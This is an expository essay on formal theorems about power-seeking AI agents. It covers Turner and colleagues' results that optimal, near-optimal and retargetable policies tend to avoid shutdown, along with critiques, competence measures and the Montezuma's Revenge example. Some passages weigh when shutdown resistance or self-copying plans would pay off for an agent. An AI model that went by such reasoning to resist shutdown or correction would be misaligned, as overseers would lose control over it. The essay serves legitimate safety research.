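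The second theorem applies to many more environments because it ignores delays. It concerns agents that maximise their **average reward** over an endless future. This average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, which is either staying in one state or cycling through several, and not on what happens on the way there. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and the remaining patterns share no states with either, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The candy diagram does satisfy these conditions.

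The result about shutdown follows from this. For any state where an agent could stay forever, optimal policies for average reward tend to end up somewhere else, as long as the agent has another such state available. If it has at least two others, the tendency is stronger than an even split. For most goals, a robot should not stand idle in the centre of a room forever, but it may still cross the centre to get somewhere else. An agent can't leave shutdown, though, so an optimal policy that doesn't end there must avoid it completely.

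Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying the reward function. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns of play available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any resemble the game's real score.

The theorem about average reward predicts where an agent will tend to end up, which may not determine its next move. The next move is clearest at a fork where the two branches lead to entirely separate outcomes and one branch leads to more of them. The action that leads to more outcomes then tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. The paper also leaves a small gap between maximizing average reward and maximizing discounted reward with a discount rate close to 1. POWER changes smoothly with the discount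 rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit as the rate approaches 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimality to future work.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but it does not prove that optimal agents gather resources at all. It also leaves open the formal question of when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Its theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli later replaced optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. Turner also came to reject the idea that a reward function used in training is the trained agent's goal.

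### Which environments the theorems cover

One critic, who had spent more than 40 hours on successive versions of the paper, complained in an online discussion that it never gives a simple description of the environments its main claim applies to. He counted about 19 substantial definitions that a reader would need, and he saw no argument that the environments satisfying them were the important ones. He thought people should not cite the paper as a formal proof of a central argument about AI risk.

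To show the difficulty, he described a car on a one-way street with five places in a row. At each place the car can stay forever or move on, and the last place represents shutdown. A car that stays at the first place can still reach all five, so staying has the most POWER. But the first place is the best place to stop for only a fifth of goals, and the car should move on for the rest.

Turner replied that the example fits the theorems. For four fifths of goals, the car should stop before the last place, so optimal policies still tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem doesn't favour staying at the first place over moving on, because a car that stays for now can still reach the other four places later. He offered a simpler version of the condition for far-sighted agents, which compares two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, where one set contains a copy of the other. He agreed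 that the paper should have explained this better. On why these environments matter, he said he could apply the theorems to almost every new environment he thought of, except those with known problems such as incomplete observation.

They also disagreed about a robot walking through a room with a vase. The paper suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, because a robot that leaves it intact can do everything it could do after breaking it, and can still break it later. The critic pointed out that for every goal that favours an intact vase, there is a matching goal that favours a broken one. Turner then narrowed the claim to say only that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. A robot whose goal favours a broken vase may still break it eventually, so the example is less reassuring about the vase than the paper's wording suggests.

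Randomness is a more serious limitation. The critic imagined a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. An agent that runs into a ghost knows exactly what the final screen will be, but one that survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, because it doesn't know where the ghosts will be. Surviving therefore leads to a range of gambles, none of which is a copy of the certain outcome, so the theorem doesn't apply. Staying alive would presumably still suit most goals, but that would need another proof. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to meet.

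So the criticism is fair as a comment on how the paper presents its results, and in noisy environments it also limits what the paper proves. It weakens the basic idea less. There are still more ways for a goal to favour a branch with more outcomes when no exact copy exists, but we can't then use the theorem to work out how many more.

### What the goals are about

The results depend even more on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the agent in the candy diagram has two buttons, and in the waiting state the left one gives it chocolate and the right one gives it a hug. After taking the candy, the agent can still press the buttons, but they do nothing. If goals concern only what the agent gets, there are three outcomes, and waiting leads to two of them. But if goals can also concern which button the agent presses, "candy, then left" and "candy, then right" are different outcomes. Each first move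 then leads to two of the four outcomes, and waiting is optimal for only half of the goals.

Turner examined this effect with a webcam example. An agent sees a small black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the picture. If it flips the second pixel, it stays in control. With four pixels and ten moves, the number of outcomes depends on what the goals are about:

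| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Share of goals for which surviving is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture, marked "alive" or "dead" | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 262,144 | At least 262,144/262,145 |
| The whole sequence of pictures and actions | 262,144 | 262,144 | No tendency either way |

There are 4⁹ sequences because a surviving agent chooses among four pixels nine more times. In the last row, a dead agent can still choose among four useless actions nine more times, and a goal may prefer one series of useless actions to another. We can pair each history after death with a history after survival and swap their values. This turns every goal that favours surviving into one that favours dying, and vice versa, so as many goals favour surviving as dying. Turner proved this for environments without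 randomness and expected something similar in random ones.

Defining goals over histories therefore does not by itself remove the tendency to survive. The tendency is far stronger for goals about histories that contain only the agent's observations than for goals about final states. It disappears when goals can also rank the agent's own actions in any way.

This is closely related to Shah's twitching robot. If utility functions like the one built to fit its twitches count as goals, there are as many goals for a dead agent's useless movements as for a living agent's achievements. Coherent preferences correspond to a utility function, so swapping outcomes has the same effect on both. If an agent has coherent preferences about outcomes in an environment that the theorems cover, Turner takes this as some evidence that it will keep its options open. But if we know only that its preferences about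 histories of actions and observations are coherent, we can't infer anything about what it will do. This agrees with Shah's objection to the coherence argument, though a version of the argument survives if we also assume that the agent's preferences are about outcomes in such an environment.

Saying that goals must be about the world does not fully capture that assumption, because a sufficiently detailed description of the world may include a record of everything the agent has done. The paper's critic noted that adding a log of past actions to each state can turn any environment into a tree in which no position has more POWER than another. No log needs to be added if the environment's laws are reversible and the agent can observe everything, because the present state already reveals which actions led to it. Ngo's traveller relied on small differences of this kind to avoid being called inconsistent.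 The theorems support a prediction of power-seeking only if goals ignore most such details.

Goals about actions can still favour survival, as the goal of twitching as much as possible does. But counting all possible goals no longer gives us a reason to expect survival, because that goal has a counterpart that favours the useless movements of a robot that is switched off. Before applying the theorems to a real machine, we would need evidence that its goals concern outcomes it could not bring about once switched off. Even then, it is disputed whether what holds for most possible goals also holds for the goals of actual machines, and Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish that agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

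## Competent policies that fall short of optimal

Nobody has built an agent that follows an optimal policy for anything as hard as Go or chess. In the sixth version of their paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results are ill-suited to policies that are only close to optimal. Turner notes in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that reinforcement learning researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal. That is a reason to start with optimal policies, but it doesn't tell us how close to optimal a policy must be for the results to apply.

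*Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2021) explains why it matters whether merely competent policies seek power. An optimal strategy often relies on subtle tricks that nobody could find without checking every possibility, so it may look different from a competent one. If only optimal policies seek power, studying the problem is probably a waste of time, because nobody will build such a policy soon. If competent policies seek power too, anyone who waits for optimality before looking for the problem will notice it too late. Shimi wanted to replace the assumption of optimality with the weaker assumptions that a system is goal-directed and has some competence.

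### Trying to win and winning

Shimi argued in *Focus* (2020) that machines, like weak chess players, can aim to win without being good at it. AlphaGo would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger program from DeepMind, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo was no longer aiming to win. He proposed measuring a system's "focus", meaning how much it is trying to achieve a goal, whether or not it succeeds:

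1. Treat the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including half-trained ones.
3. Find the policy in the collection that is closest to the system's own, for example by counting the states where the two choose different actions. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

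Suppose a learner in the candy diagram has the goal of getting a hug and updates its estimate for one state at a time. The first time it gets a hug, it learns what to choose after waiting, but not yet that waiting is worthwhile, so it may still take the candy at the start. This half-trained policy belongs to the collection, so an agent that follows it counts as fully focused on the hug, although it never gets one. That seems right for the short-sighted agent that wants a hug and takes the candy, but unfortunately the agent also counts as fully focused on candy.

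The collection is hard to define. If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, the collection includes every policy, and every policy counts as fully focused on every goal. Shimi suggested that training should have to update every state at least once. But a Go program that had visited every position would be extremely strong, so under this rule focus would again require competence. One critic imagined someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. A policy that had already learned about every fruit would have avoided it, so the person would count as less focused for making a sensible experiment. Shimi gave up the rule and said he had no good replacement.

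One commenter on *Focus* objected that a machine that cares only about fetching bananas is also fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". One remedy is to test it in several environments, including one with no bananas and a chess position where it could win in one move. Another described a long row of states in which an agent can either step forward or return to the beginning. An agent that wants to reach the tenth state and one that wants to reach the eleventh act differently only in the tenth, so their policies are almost identical by Shimi's measure. By the same measure, a policy that resists shutdown only when someone reaches for the switch may be almost identical to one that never resists.

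A researcher who had built a related model separated competence from effort. Agents in this model search for a plan with limited computation, using rules of thumb to judge which positions look promising. An agent may lose because its rules of thumb are poor or because it stops searching too soon. If it stops before finding a way to the goal, it heads for the most promising position it has found. This suggests one way a weak planner could seek power. If positions with many options look promising to it, it will keep its options open without having worked out what it would use them for.

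In their 2021 review, Shimi, Campolo and Collman also divided competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how much a system can achieve, such as the range of opponents it can beat. *Efficiency* is how quickly it gets there, such as how few moves it needs. They expect only efficiency to rise with goal-directedness. Gaining power mainly raises what an agent can achieve, so a weakly goal-directed agent may have as much reason to want power as a strongly goal-directed one, but be worse at getting it.

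### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that joins competence and goal-directedness. She calls it goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has a score of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some set of prior beliefs ζ about the environment, for which every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

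K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. ζ₀ is a standard set of beliefs that gives simple environments more weight, and D measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from it. If the utility function and the penalty for unusual beliefs total 1,000 bits, and every policy that does at least as well as the agent's takes 5,000 bits or more, then the agent's policy scores at least 4,000. A high score means that a short description of a goal accounts for behaviour that no short program could match.

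The utility function made to fit the twitching robot scores poorly on this measure, because it is about as long as the robot's policy. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is certain something terrible will happen if it does anything else, but D penalises such contrived beliefs. Perfect play at a simple game can have a short description, since a program could find it by trying everything. Kosoy therefore defined another version that counts time and memory as well as length.

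With the goal and beliefs held fixed, a policy with a higher score also achieves more expected utility. Suppose policy A scores higher than policy B. Then some policy that does at least as well as B is simpler than every policy that does at least as well as A. That simpler policy must do worse than A, so B does too. The weak chess player therefore scores lower than the strong one, however hard both try. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a similar feature.

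No policy can score more than the length of its own description, because it always does as well as itself. The policies for the candy diagram take only a few bits to describe, so we can't learn much about them from the measure. It is meant for agents that cope with a huge variety of environments, as is the older measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*. Theirs measures only competence at the goals an agent's environments set, so an agent that brilliantly pursued some other goal could score badly. Kosoy's measure uses whatever goal fits the agent best.

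A high score would be more useful for predicting behaviour if it identified a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that it nearly does, in the sense that if a policy scores highly enough for two different goals, the best policy for either should do almost as well at the other. She later thought her exact statement was probably false, though a corrected version might be true. The measure doesn't require the goal to be long-term, so even a very high score alone would not be a reason to expect power-seeking.

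### Any policy that is good enough

Another approach keeps the theorems' idea of a goal but no longer requires the policy to be optimal. Suppose the agent in the candy diagram is far-sighted, and the rewards for candy, chocolate and a hug are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A deterministic policy counts as good enough if its average reward is within e of the best possible. To meet this standard, the agent must wait under some goals, must take the candy under others, and can do either under the rest.

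A goal forces waiting if chocolate or the hug beats candy by more than e. If candy is worth c, the chance of this is 1 − (c + e)². Adding up over all values of c from 0 to 1 − e gives

share that forces waiting = 2/3 − e + e³/3

A goal forces candy if candy beats both alternatives by more than e. The same method gives

share that forces candy = (1 − e)³/3

| Tolerance e | Goals that force waiting | Goals that force candy | Goals that leave it open |
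|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 4.2% | 75.0% |

The best of the three outcomes is worth 0.75 on average and a random one is worth 0.5, so an optimal policy gains only 0.25 over random choice. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore fairly generous, and 0.5 is very lax.

With a tolerance of 0.1, most goals still require the agent to wait, whatever it does when both options are acceptable. This stops being true at a tolerance of about 0.17. At 0.5, an agent that waits whenever the tolerance allows will wait under 95.8% of goals, while one that takes the candy whenever the tolerance allows will wait under 20.8%. Both are within the tolerance, so knowing that an agent is near-optimal no longer tells us whether it will wait under most goals. We would also have to know which acceptable option it tends to choose, and that depends on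 how people designed or trained it.

The asymmetry between waiting and candy remains, though. At a tolerance of e, goals that force waiting outnumber those that force candy by (2 + e) to (1 − e), which is 2 to 1 for an optimal agent and 5 to 1 at a tolerance of 0.5. This is because the better of two outcomes is more likely than a single outcome to win by a wide margin. If agents tossed a coin whenever their goal left the choice open, they would still wait for 58.3% of goals at a tolerance of 0.5. But if they had a strong enough habit of taking the candy in those cases, they would take it for most goals.

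If "candy" stands for shutdown, the goals that force an agent to get it are the reassuring ones. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied how reliably agents that shut down in one environment still do so in a different one. They use near-optimal policies to model highly capable agents, although they think near-optimality is extremely unlikely ever to be achievable for real-world goals and is more realistic in restricted settings such as chess. They prove that if every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal that doesn't "play dead" shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average.

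An agent plays dead by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state may change the environment by an arbitrarily small amount, yet some near-optimal policies may then never shut down. The theorem also requires us to know which reward function the agent is nearly optimal for. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't solve the problem of an agent learning a different goal from the one its designers trained it on.

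### Options that an agent can't use

A tolerance for error treats the agent's shortcomings as slack. But an agent may also know about its own shortcomings and plan around them. Suppose that after waiting, the agent picks the better of chocolate and the hug with probability q, and otherwise chooses between them at random. The better one is worth 2/3 on average and a random one is worth 1/2, so the average value of waiting is

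2q/3 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + q/6

With uniform rewards, this is also the share of goals for which the agent should wait. The share is two thirds for an agent that always chooses well and one half for one that always chooses at random. Replacing q with the discount rate gives the earlier formula for an impatient agent, so in this example poor judgement weakens the case for waiting in the same way that impatience does.

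Having more options helps a poor chooser less than we might expect. If waiting led to 100 outcomes, a perfect chooser should wait under 99% of goals. A chooser that finds the best outcome only a third of the time, and otherwise picks at random, should wait under 66.3% of goals, slightly less than a perfect chooser with only two outcomes to choose from. An agent that reliably picks the *worse* of two outcomes should wait under only a third of goals, so it usually has good reason to give up the choice.

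The variant of POWER that Turner and colleagues based on the policies an agent would actually come up with captures this effect. Let pol be a rule that takes each reward function R and gives the policy the agent would use for it. The agent's power in state s is then

POWER_pol(s, γ) = average over R of [ (1 − γ) × V_pol(s′, γ) ]

where s′ is the next state and V_pol is the expected return from following the agent's own policy. For a far-sighted agent in the candy diagram, this comes to 1/2 after taking the candy and 1/2 + q/6 after waiting. An agent that always acts at random has the same power in every state if the rewards are independent and identically distributed, so it has nothing to gain by seeking more.

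An agent can also gain power in this sense just by learning more, which fits Omohundro's prediction that machines would try to improve themselves. Under this variant, unlike the original, a tiny change in the discount rate can make the agent's power jump, because the agent may switch to a very different policy.

The agent's actual choice may differ from the best choice given its skill. If it chooses badly but believes it chooses perfectly, it will wait under two thirds of goals, whatever the real value of q. Overconfident agents may therefore keep their options open as often as optimal ones, even though they benefit less from those options.

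### Long plans

Seeking power usually takes many steps, which gives a fallible agent many chances to go wrong. The least worrying kind of error is a slight misjudgement of how good each state is. Turner and colleagues cite a bound for this case. If the reward function an agent optimises is never off by more than ε, its return falls short of the best possible by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.01, the limit on total loss is 0.2 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 20 at a discount rate of 0.999. The total reward available also grows, and the loss per step stays below 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.02 in the candy diagram, 64.7% of goals still require waiting.

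Mistakes in carrying out a plan can matter much more. Turner and colleagues consider an environment with eleven states in which an agent could stay forever, one of which represents shutdown. The optimal policy avoids shutdown for ten elevenths of reward functions, and they note that this holds "no matter how complex the preventative action". An optimal agent makes no mistakes, so it carries out a complicated plan as reliably as a simple one.

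Suppose the agent in the candy diagram has to complete a plan before it can choose between chocolate and the hug, and each step has a 1% chance of an irreversible slip. The number of goals that favour trying the plan depends on what happens after a slip.

| Steps in the plan | Chance of success | If a slip leaves it with candy | If a slip leaves it with chocolate or a hug at random | If a slip leaves it with a reward of 0 |
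|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 60.3% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 66.7% | 60.1% | 40.3% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 66.7% | 56.1% | 24.4% |

If the agent still gets the candy when the plan fails, it loses nothing by trying, and the plan is worth attempting for two thirds of goals, however unlikely it is to work. Resisting shutdown could be like this, since an agent that people are about to switch off may have little to lose. If a single mistake leaves the agent with nothing, trying is best for only a minority of goals once the plan has 29 or more steps. Zador's point about retaliation applies here, because people who catch a machine copying itself to another computer may undo work that served its goal, which could be worse for that goal than an ordinary shutdown.

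Thorstad's example of robbing a bank shows that an agent can lose other things it values by gaining power, even if the plan is certain to work. A fallible agent also has to consider what it would lose if the plan failed. Both kinds of loss make power-seeking less attractive than in the theorems, but the expected loss from failure shrinks as agents become more reliable. If the chance of a slip fell from 1% to 0.1% per step, a 100-step plan would succeed 90% of the time, and trying it would be the better choice for most goals even in the harshest version of the example. Agents that can notice and correct their mistakes would do better still. So an agent that avoids long, risky plans for power today may be acting sensibly given its present abilities, and an upgrade could make those plans worthwhile without changing its goal.

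All these calculations assume the agent is at least trying to get a high reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and look for a source of power-seeking that doesn't depend on how well an agent performs.

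## Decision procedures that can be pointed at many outcomes

The counting argument for optimal policies swaps values among outcomes, which turns each goal that favours candy into one that favours waiting. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli point out that this argument requires only that the agent's choice change when the values change, so it also applies to an agent that always chooses the worst outcome. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, and they prove that such procedures choose from the larger set under most settings.

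### The definition and the proof

The candy in the diagram stands for shutdown, so the three final outcomes are shutdown, chocolate and a hug. A decision procedure takes a setting, written θ, and gives a probability for each outcome. The setting is usually a utility function, but it can be anything whose parts we can rearrange. We write p(shutdown | θ) for the probability that the procedure chooses shutdown, and p(waiting | θ) for the probability that it chooses chocolate or a hug, the two outcomes beyond the waiting state.

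The procedure is **simply retargetable** from shutdown to waiting if there is one rearrangement φ that works for every setting:

if p(shutdown | θ) > p(waiting | θ), then p(shutdown | φθ) < p(waiting | φθ)

Here φθ is the setting after the rearrangement. This is enough to prove that at least as many settings favour waiting as favour shutdown. A stronger result needs several rearrangements. A procedure is **n-fold retargetable** if every orbit, meaning all the rearrangements of one setting, has n rearrangements that meet three conditions when we apply them to the settings in it that favour shutdown:

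1. Each rearrangement produces a setting that favours waiting.
2. The new setting is one of those under consideration.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 of the paper then gives, for every orbit,

number of settings that favour waiting ≥ n × number of settings that favour shutdown

As before, ties don't count on either side.

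The proof is easy to follow for a maximiser that values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and we can swap its value with that of chocolate or the hug. The table lists the values of shutdown, chocolate and the hug, in that order.

| Setting that favours shutdown | After swapping shutdown and chocolate | After swapping shutdown and the hug |
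|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

The four new settings are all different, and a maximiser waits under each of them. So the maximiser is 2-fold retargetable, and twice as many settings favour waiting as favour shutdown.

The general proof works the same way. If k settings in an orbit favour shutdown, each of the n rearrangements turns them into k settings that favour waiting. These k settings are all different, because undoing the rearrangement recovers the originals. The third condition rules out any overlap between the n sets, so the orbit contains at least nk settings that favour waiting.

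The proof doesn't depend on how the procedure decides. Optimality matters only when we check that a maximiser meets the first condition, and other procedures can meet it for other reasons.

### Which procedures are retargetable

The next table shows the chance that each of six procedures, applied to the same values, chooses shutdown when shutdown has the highest, middle or lowest value. Each case covers two of the six settings.

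| Procedure | Shutdown highest | Shutdown middle | Shutdown lowest | Settings that favour shutdown | Settings that favour waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 4 |
| Minimiser (picks the worst outcome) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4 |
| Satisficer (accepts anything worth at least 3) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer (draws from the top half) | 67% | 33% | 0% | 2 | 4 |
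| Random choice of outcome | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 6 |
| Stubborn (always picks shutdown) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 | 0 |

Only the stubborn procedure cannot be retargeted from shutdown to waiting. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result that covers the other five. If a procedure's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, and the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one, then the settings under which the procedure chooses from the larger set outnumber the rest by at least n to 1. The result applies even to an agent that always picks the second-best option.

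For every procedure except the stubborn one, the three percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, so each of these procedures chooses shutdown exactly a third of the time on average over the six settings. These procedures choose based only on the values, regardless of which outcome has which value, so they choose each outcome equally often when we average over every way of assigning the values. The average is one third because the diagram has three outcomes, and it doesn't depend on how well a procedure pursues a goal.

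**Satisficers** choose at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Despite these modest standards, they still tend to favour survival over shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the settings strictly favour survival for the satisficer, as for the maximiser. By their own figures it is only one third, with ties in the rest, but the theorem still holds because no setting favours shutdown.

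With more outcomes, an agent with modest standards can be less likely to shut down than a maximiser. Suppose 100 outcomes lie beyond the waiting state, which makes 101 including shutdown, and the agent accepts any of the best 50. Even if its utility function ranks shutdown first, it chooses shutdown only 2% of the time, because 49 other outcomes are also acceptable. A maximiser with the same utility function would always shut down.

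This depends on the satisficer choosing at random. If it instead checked its options in a fixed order, starting with shutdown, and took the first one that was good enough, it would shut down under four of the six settings in the small example. Such a satisficer is not retargetable from shutdown to waiting, and the general result doesn't cover it, because its choice depends on the order of the options as well as their values. Real agents with modest standards might well take whichever acceptable option is easiest to reach.

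A **quantilizer** is a proposed way to limit how hard an agent optimises. It starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each option, and draws at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will probably get a good one, but someone who searches hard for the apple that scores best on a faulty test may pick the rotten one.

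Turner and Tadepalli's proof covers only quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. People using a quantilizer for safety would instead start from a distribution they trust. If the base distribution gives shutdown a probability of 90%, and chocolate and the hug 5% each, a quantilizer that draws from the top half chooses shutdown at least 80% of the time under all six settings. If it draws from the top 5%, it behaves exactly like a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to any base distribution in which each outcome beyond waiting is at least as likely as shutdown.

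A quantilizer can therefore avoid the tendency to survive, but only with a suitable distribution and a large enough q. *Embedded Agency* asks where people would get a distribution they could trust and how they would decide how much risk to accept. It also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

**A bandit learner** has to find out what its options are worth. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner with five arms and 100 trials. On most trials it pulls the arm that has looked best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the others at random. Afterwards it sticks with the arm it believes to be best. The rewards never vary, so trying an arm once reveals its value. The chance that the learner ends up with the best of the five arms is at least

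1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

They treat this as close to 1 and conclude that the learner is 4-fold retargetable from the first arm to the other four. But they don't specify ε, and the bound falls from 92% at ε = 0.1 to only 22% at ε = 0.01, where the conclusion can be false. At ε = 0.01, a learner that begins with the first arm and has very low initial estimates for the others will probably stay with the first arm if it is one of the three best. It favours the first arm under 60% of the possible reward orderings, compared with 20% for a well-informed learner.

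So a learner has to explore enough before its choice follows the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect, but haven't proved, that if a procedure gradually approaches one that tends to choose the larger set, it will usually show the same tendency after some finite time. Their example is value iteration, a standard method of computing an optimal policy by repeated improvement.

### Choosing an outcome and choosing an action

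A procedure can be retargetable over its actions without being retargetable over their results. For example, a video game player might be able to move up, down, left or right, or jump, but die immediately unless the first move is down. An agent that cares only about a reward attached to its first action is 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other actions, so it dies under most settings. An agent that cares about where it ends up moves down under most settings if most of the possible endings require it to be alive.

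Only retargetability over outcomes supports the argument that agents will keep their options open. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice. People usually want a machine to achieve a result and don't care which action it takes first.

The same distinction explains how a random procedure can "tend to seek power". Picking an outcome at random differs from acting at random at each step, just as driving to a randomly chosen town differs from turning the steering wheel at random. In the candy diagram, an agent that acts at random waits half the time, while one that picks an outcome at random waits two thirds of the time.

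The difference is much larger on longer routes. Suppose an agent has to pass ten points, and at each one it can either continue or stop for good. If it passes all ten, it can choose among 1,000 outcomes. An agent that acts at random passes all ten about 0.1% of the time. An agent that picks at random from all 1,010 outcomes, including the ten stopping points, and then reaches the one it picked does so 99% of the time. The second agent has no preference among outcomes, but it needs a lot of skill to reach whichever one it picks.

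This skill is a hidden assumption in the results about choosing outcomes, because they start from the set of things the agent can bring about, which already depends on its competence. Randomness is also still a problem, as in the version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts. If waiting leads only to gambles, the general result about expected utility doesn't apply. A procedure that chooses among such gambles might still be retargetable, but someone would have to check that separately.

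### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoiding traps and collecting keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for learning programs because they have to do many things right before they score any points. The first room contains a key that the player needs to get out, and the other items are elsewhere. Far more can happen outside the first room than inside it, so leaving corresponds to waiting in the candy diagram.

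They begin with an agent that assigns a value to every possible screen and maximises the value of the one it sees after 1,000 steps. They prove that for each assignment of values that favours staying in the first room, at least n assignments favour leaving. Here n is the number of possible final screens that require leaving the room divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They don't calculate n, but it should be very large, because screens differ in the room, the score and the items collected.

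An agent could also leave the first room, come back, and end on a screen it could have reached by staying. The proof counts that screen among those that don't require leaving, so it probably understates how often the agent leaves.

Designers don't write a separate reward for every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards with only four numbers, one for each type of item. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item in turn gives three rearrangements, so at least three times as many settings of the four numbers make a maximiser leave the room as make it stay.

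These results concern maximisers, which could in principle check every sequence of moves, whereas real programs have to learn. DQN, a well-known learning program from 2015, scored zero in published tests on this game, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. It therefore never received a reward for any item, so changing the four item values would not have changed its experience or the behaviour it learned. In this game DQN resembles the stubborn procedure, but only because it can't discover the alternatives.

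A program that explored three more rooms could find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if a program stays in the first room, it must assign the key a higher value than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. This argument is flawed because they also say the program could finish with both items. If both have positive value, having both is better than having only the key, so a program that finds the best result will never stay in the first room. It still counts as retargetable, but only because no setting of these positive values makes it stay.

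They expect Go-Explore, a later program that did solve the game, to be more retargetable still, since it can discover many more items and remember how to get back to them. The paper reports no experiment in which anyone swapped the rewards and retrained a program, so the evidence for its claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Maximisers leave the first room under most settings | Proof, assuming many more final screens require leaving |
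| The ratio is at least 3 to 1 when only items have value | Proof |
| DQN is not retargetable away from the first room | Inference from published scores |
| A program that explores three more rooms is retargetable | Short argument, assuming it learns to get the sword |
| Go-Explore is more retargetable than DQN | Informal judgement |
| More impressive learning methods are generally more retargetable | Speculation, as Turner and Tadepalli call it |

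Even a good explorer can fail to respond to the reward if the reward is uninformative. When every item is worth zero, swapping the values has no effect, and trained programs tend to stay where they are. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case.

The comparison between DQN and a better explorer suggests that in this game competence makes survival and exploration more common across settings. A poor learner behaves the same way whatever its reward, while a better one begins to behave as the theorems about maximisers predict. It doesn't have to be perfect to do this, since it may need to find only a few of the outcomes outside the first room.

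### Goals without retargetability, and the reverse

Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to a training process and power-seeking to the policies it produces. A finished policy usually has no settings to rearrange. A chess program has such settings if its user can change the value of each piece, but not if it can only try to win. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise says that the theorem as a whole describes tendencies across possible objectives and not "facts about any fixed agent".

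Retargetability is also quite separate from goal-directedness. The candy diagram, with candy as shutdown, contains examples of every combination:

| Procedure | Does it have a goal? | Is it retargetable from shutdown to waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best outcome for any utility function we give it | Yes | Yes |
| Always waits out of habit, then tosses a coin | No | Yes |
| Plans expertly, but only ever to get itself shut down | Yes | No |
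| Always shuts down out of habit | No | No |

The agent that always waits counts as retargetable, even though nothing can change its first move. The definition requires only that any setting that favours shutdown can be rearranged into one that favours waiting, and this agent has no settings that favour shutdown. It therefore meets the conditions for every value of n, but the theorem then implies only that the agent waits, which we already knew.

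We could exclude such cases by requiring the settings to make a difference, but a procedure without a goal could still meet that requirement. Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. It has no goal, but it is 5-fold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with each of the five other numbers.

The agent that picks an outcome at random is a less clear example of aimlessness. Once it has picked a hug, it works out how to get one and may adapt if something blocks the way. During that run, it could meet a fairly demanding definition of goal-directedness. It lacks a goal only in the sense that its choice didn't depend on anything about the hug.

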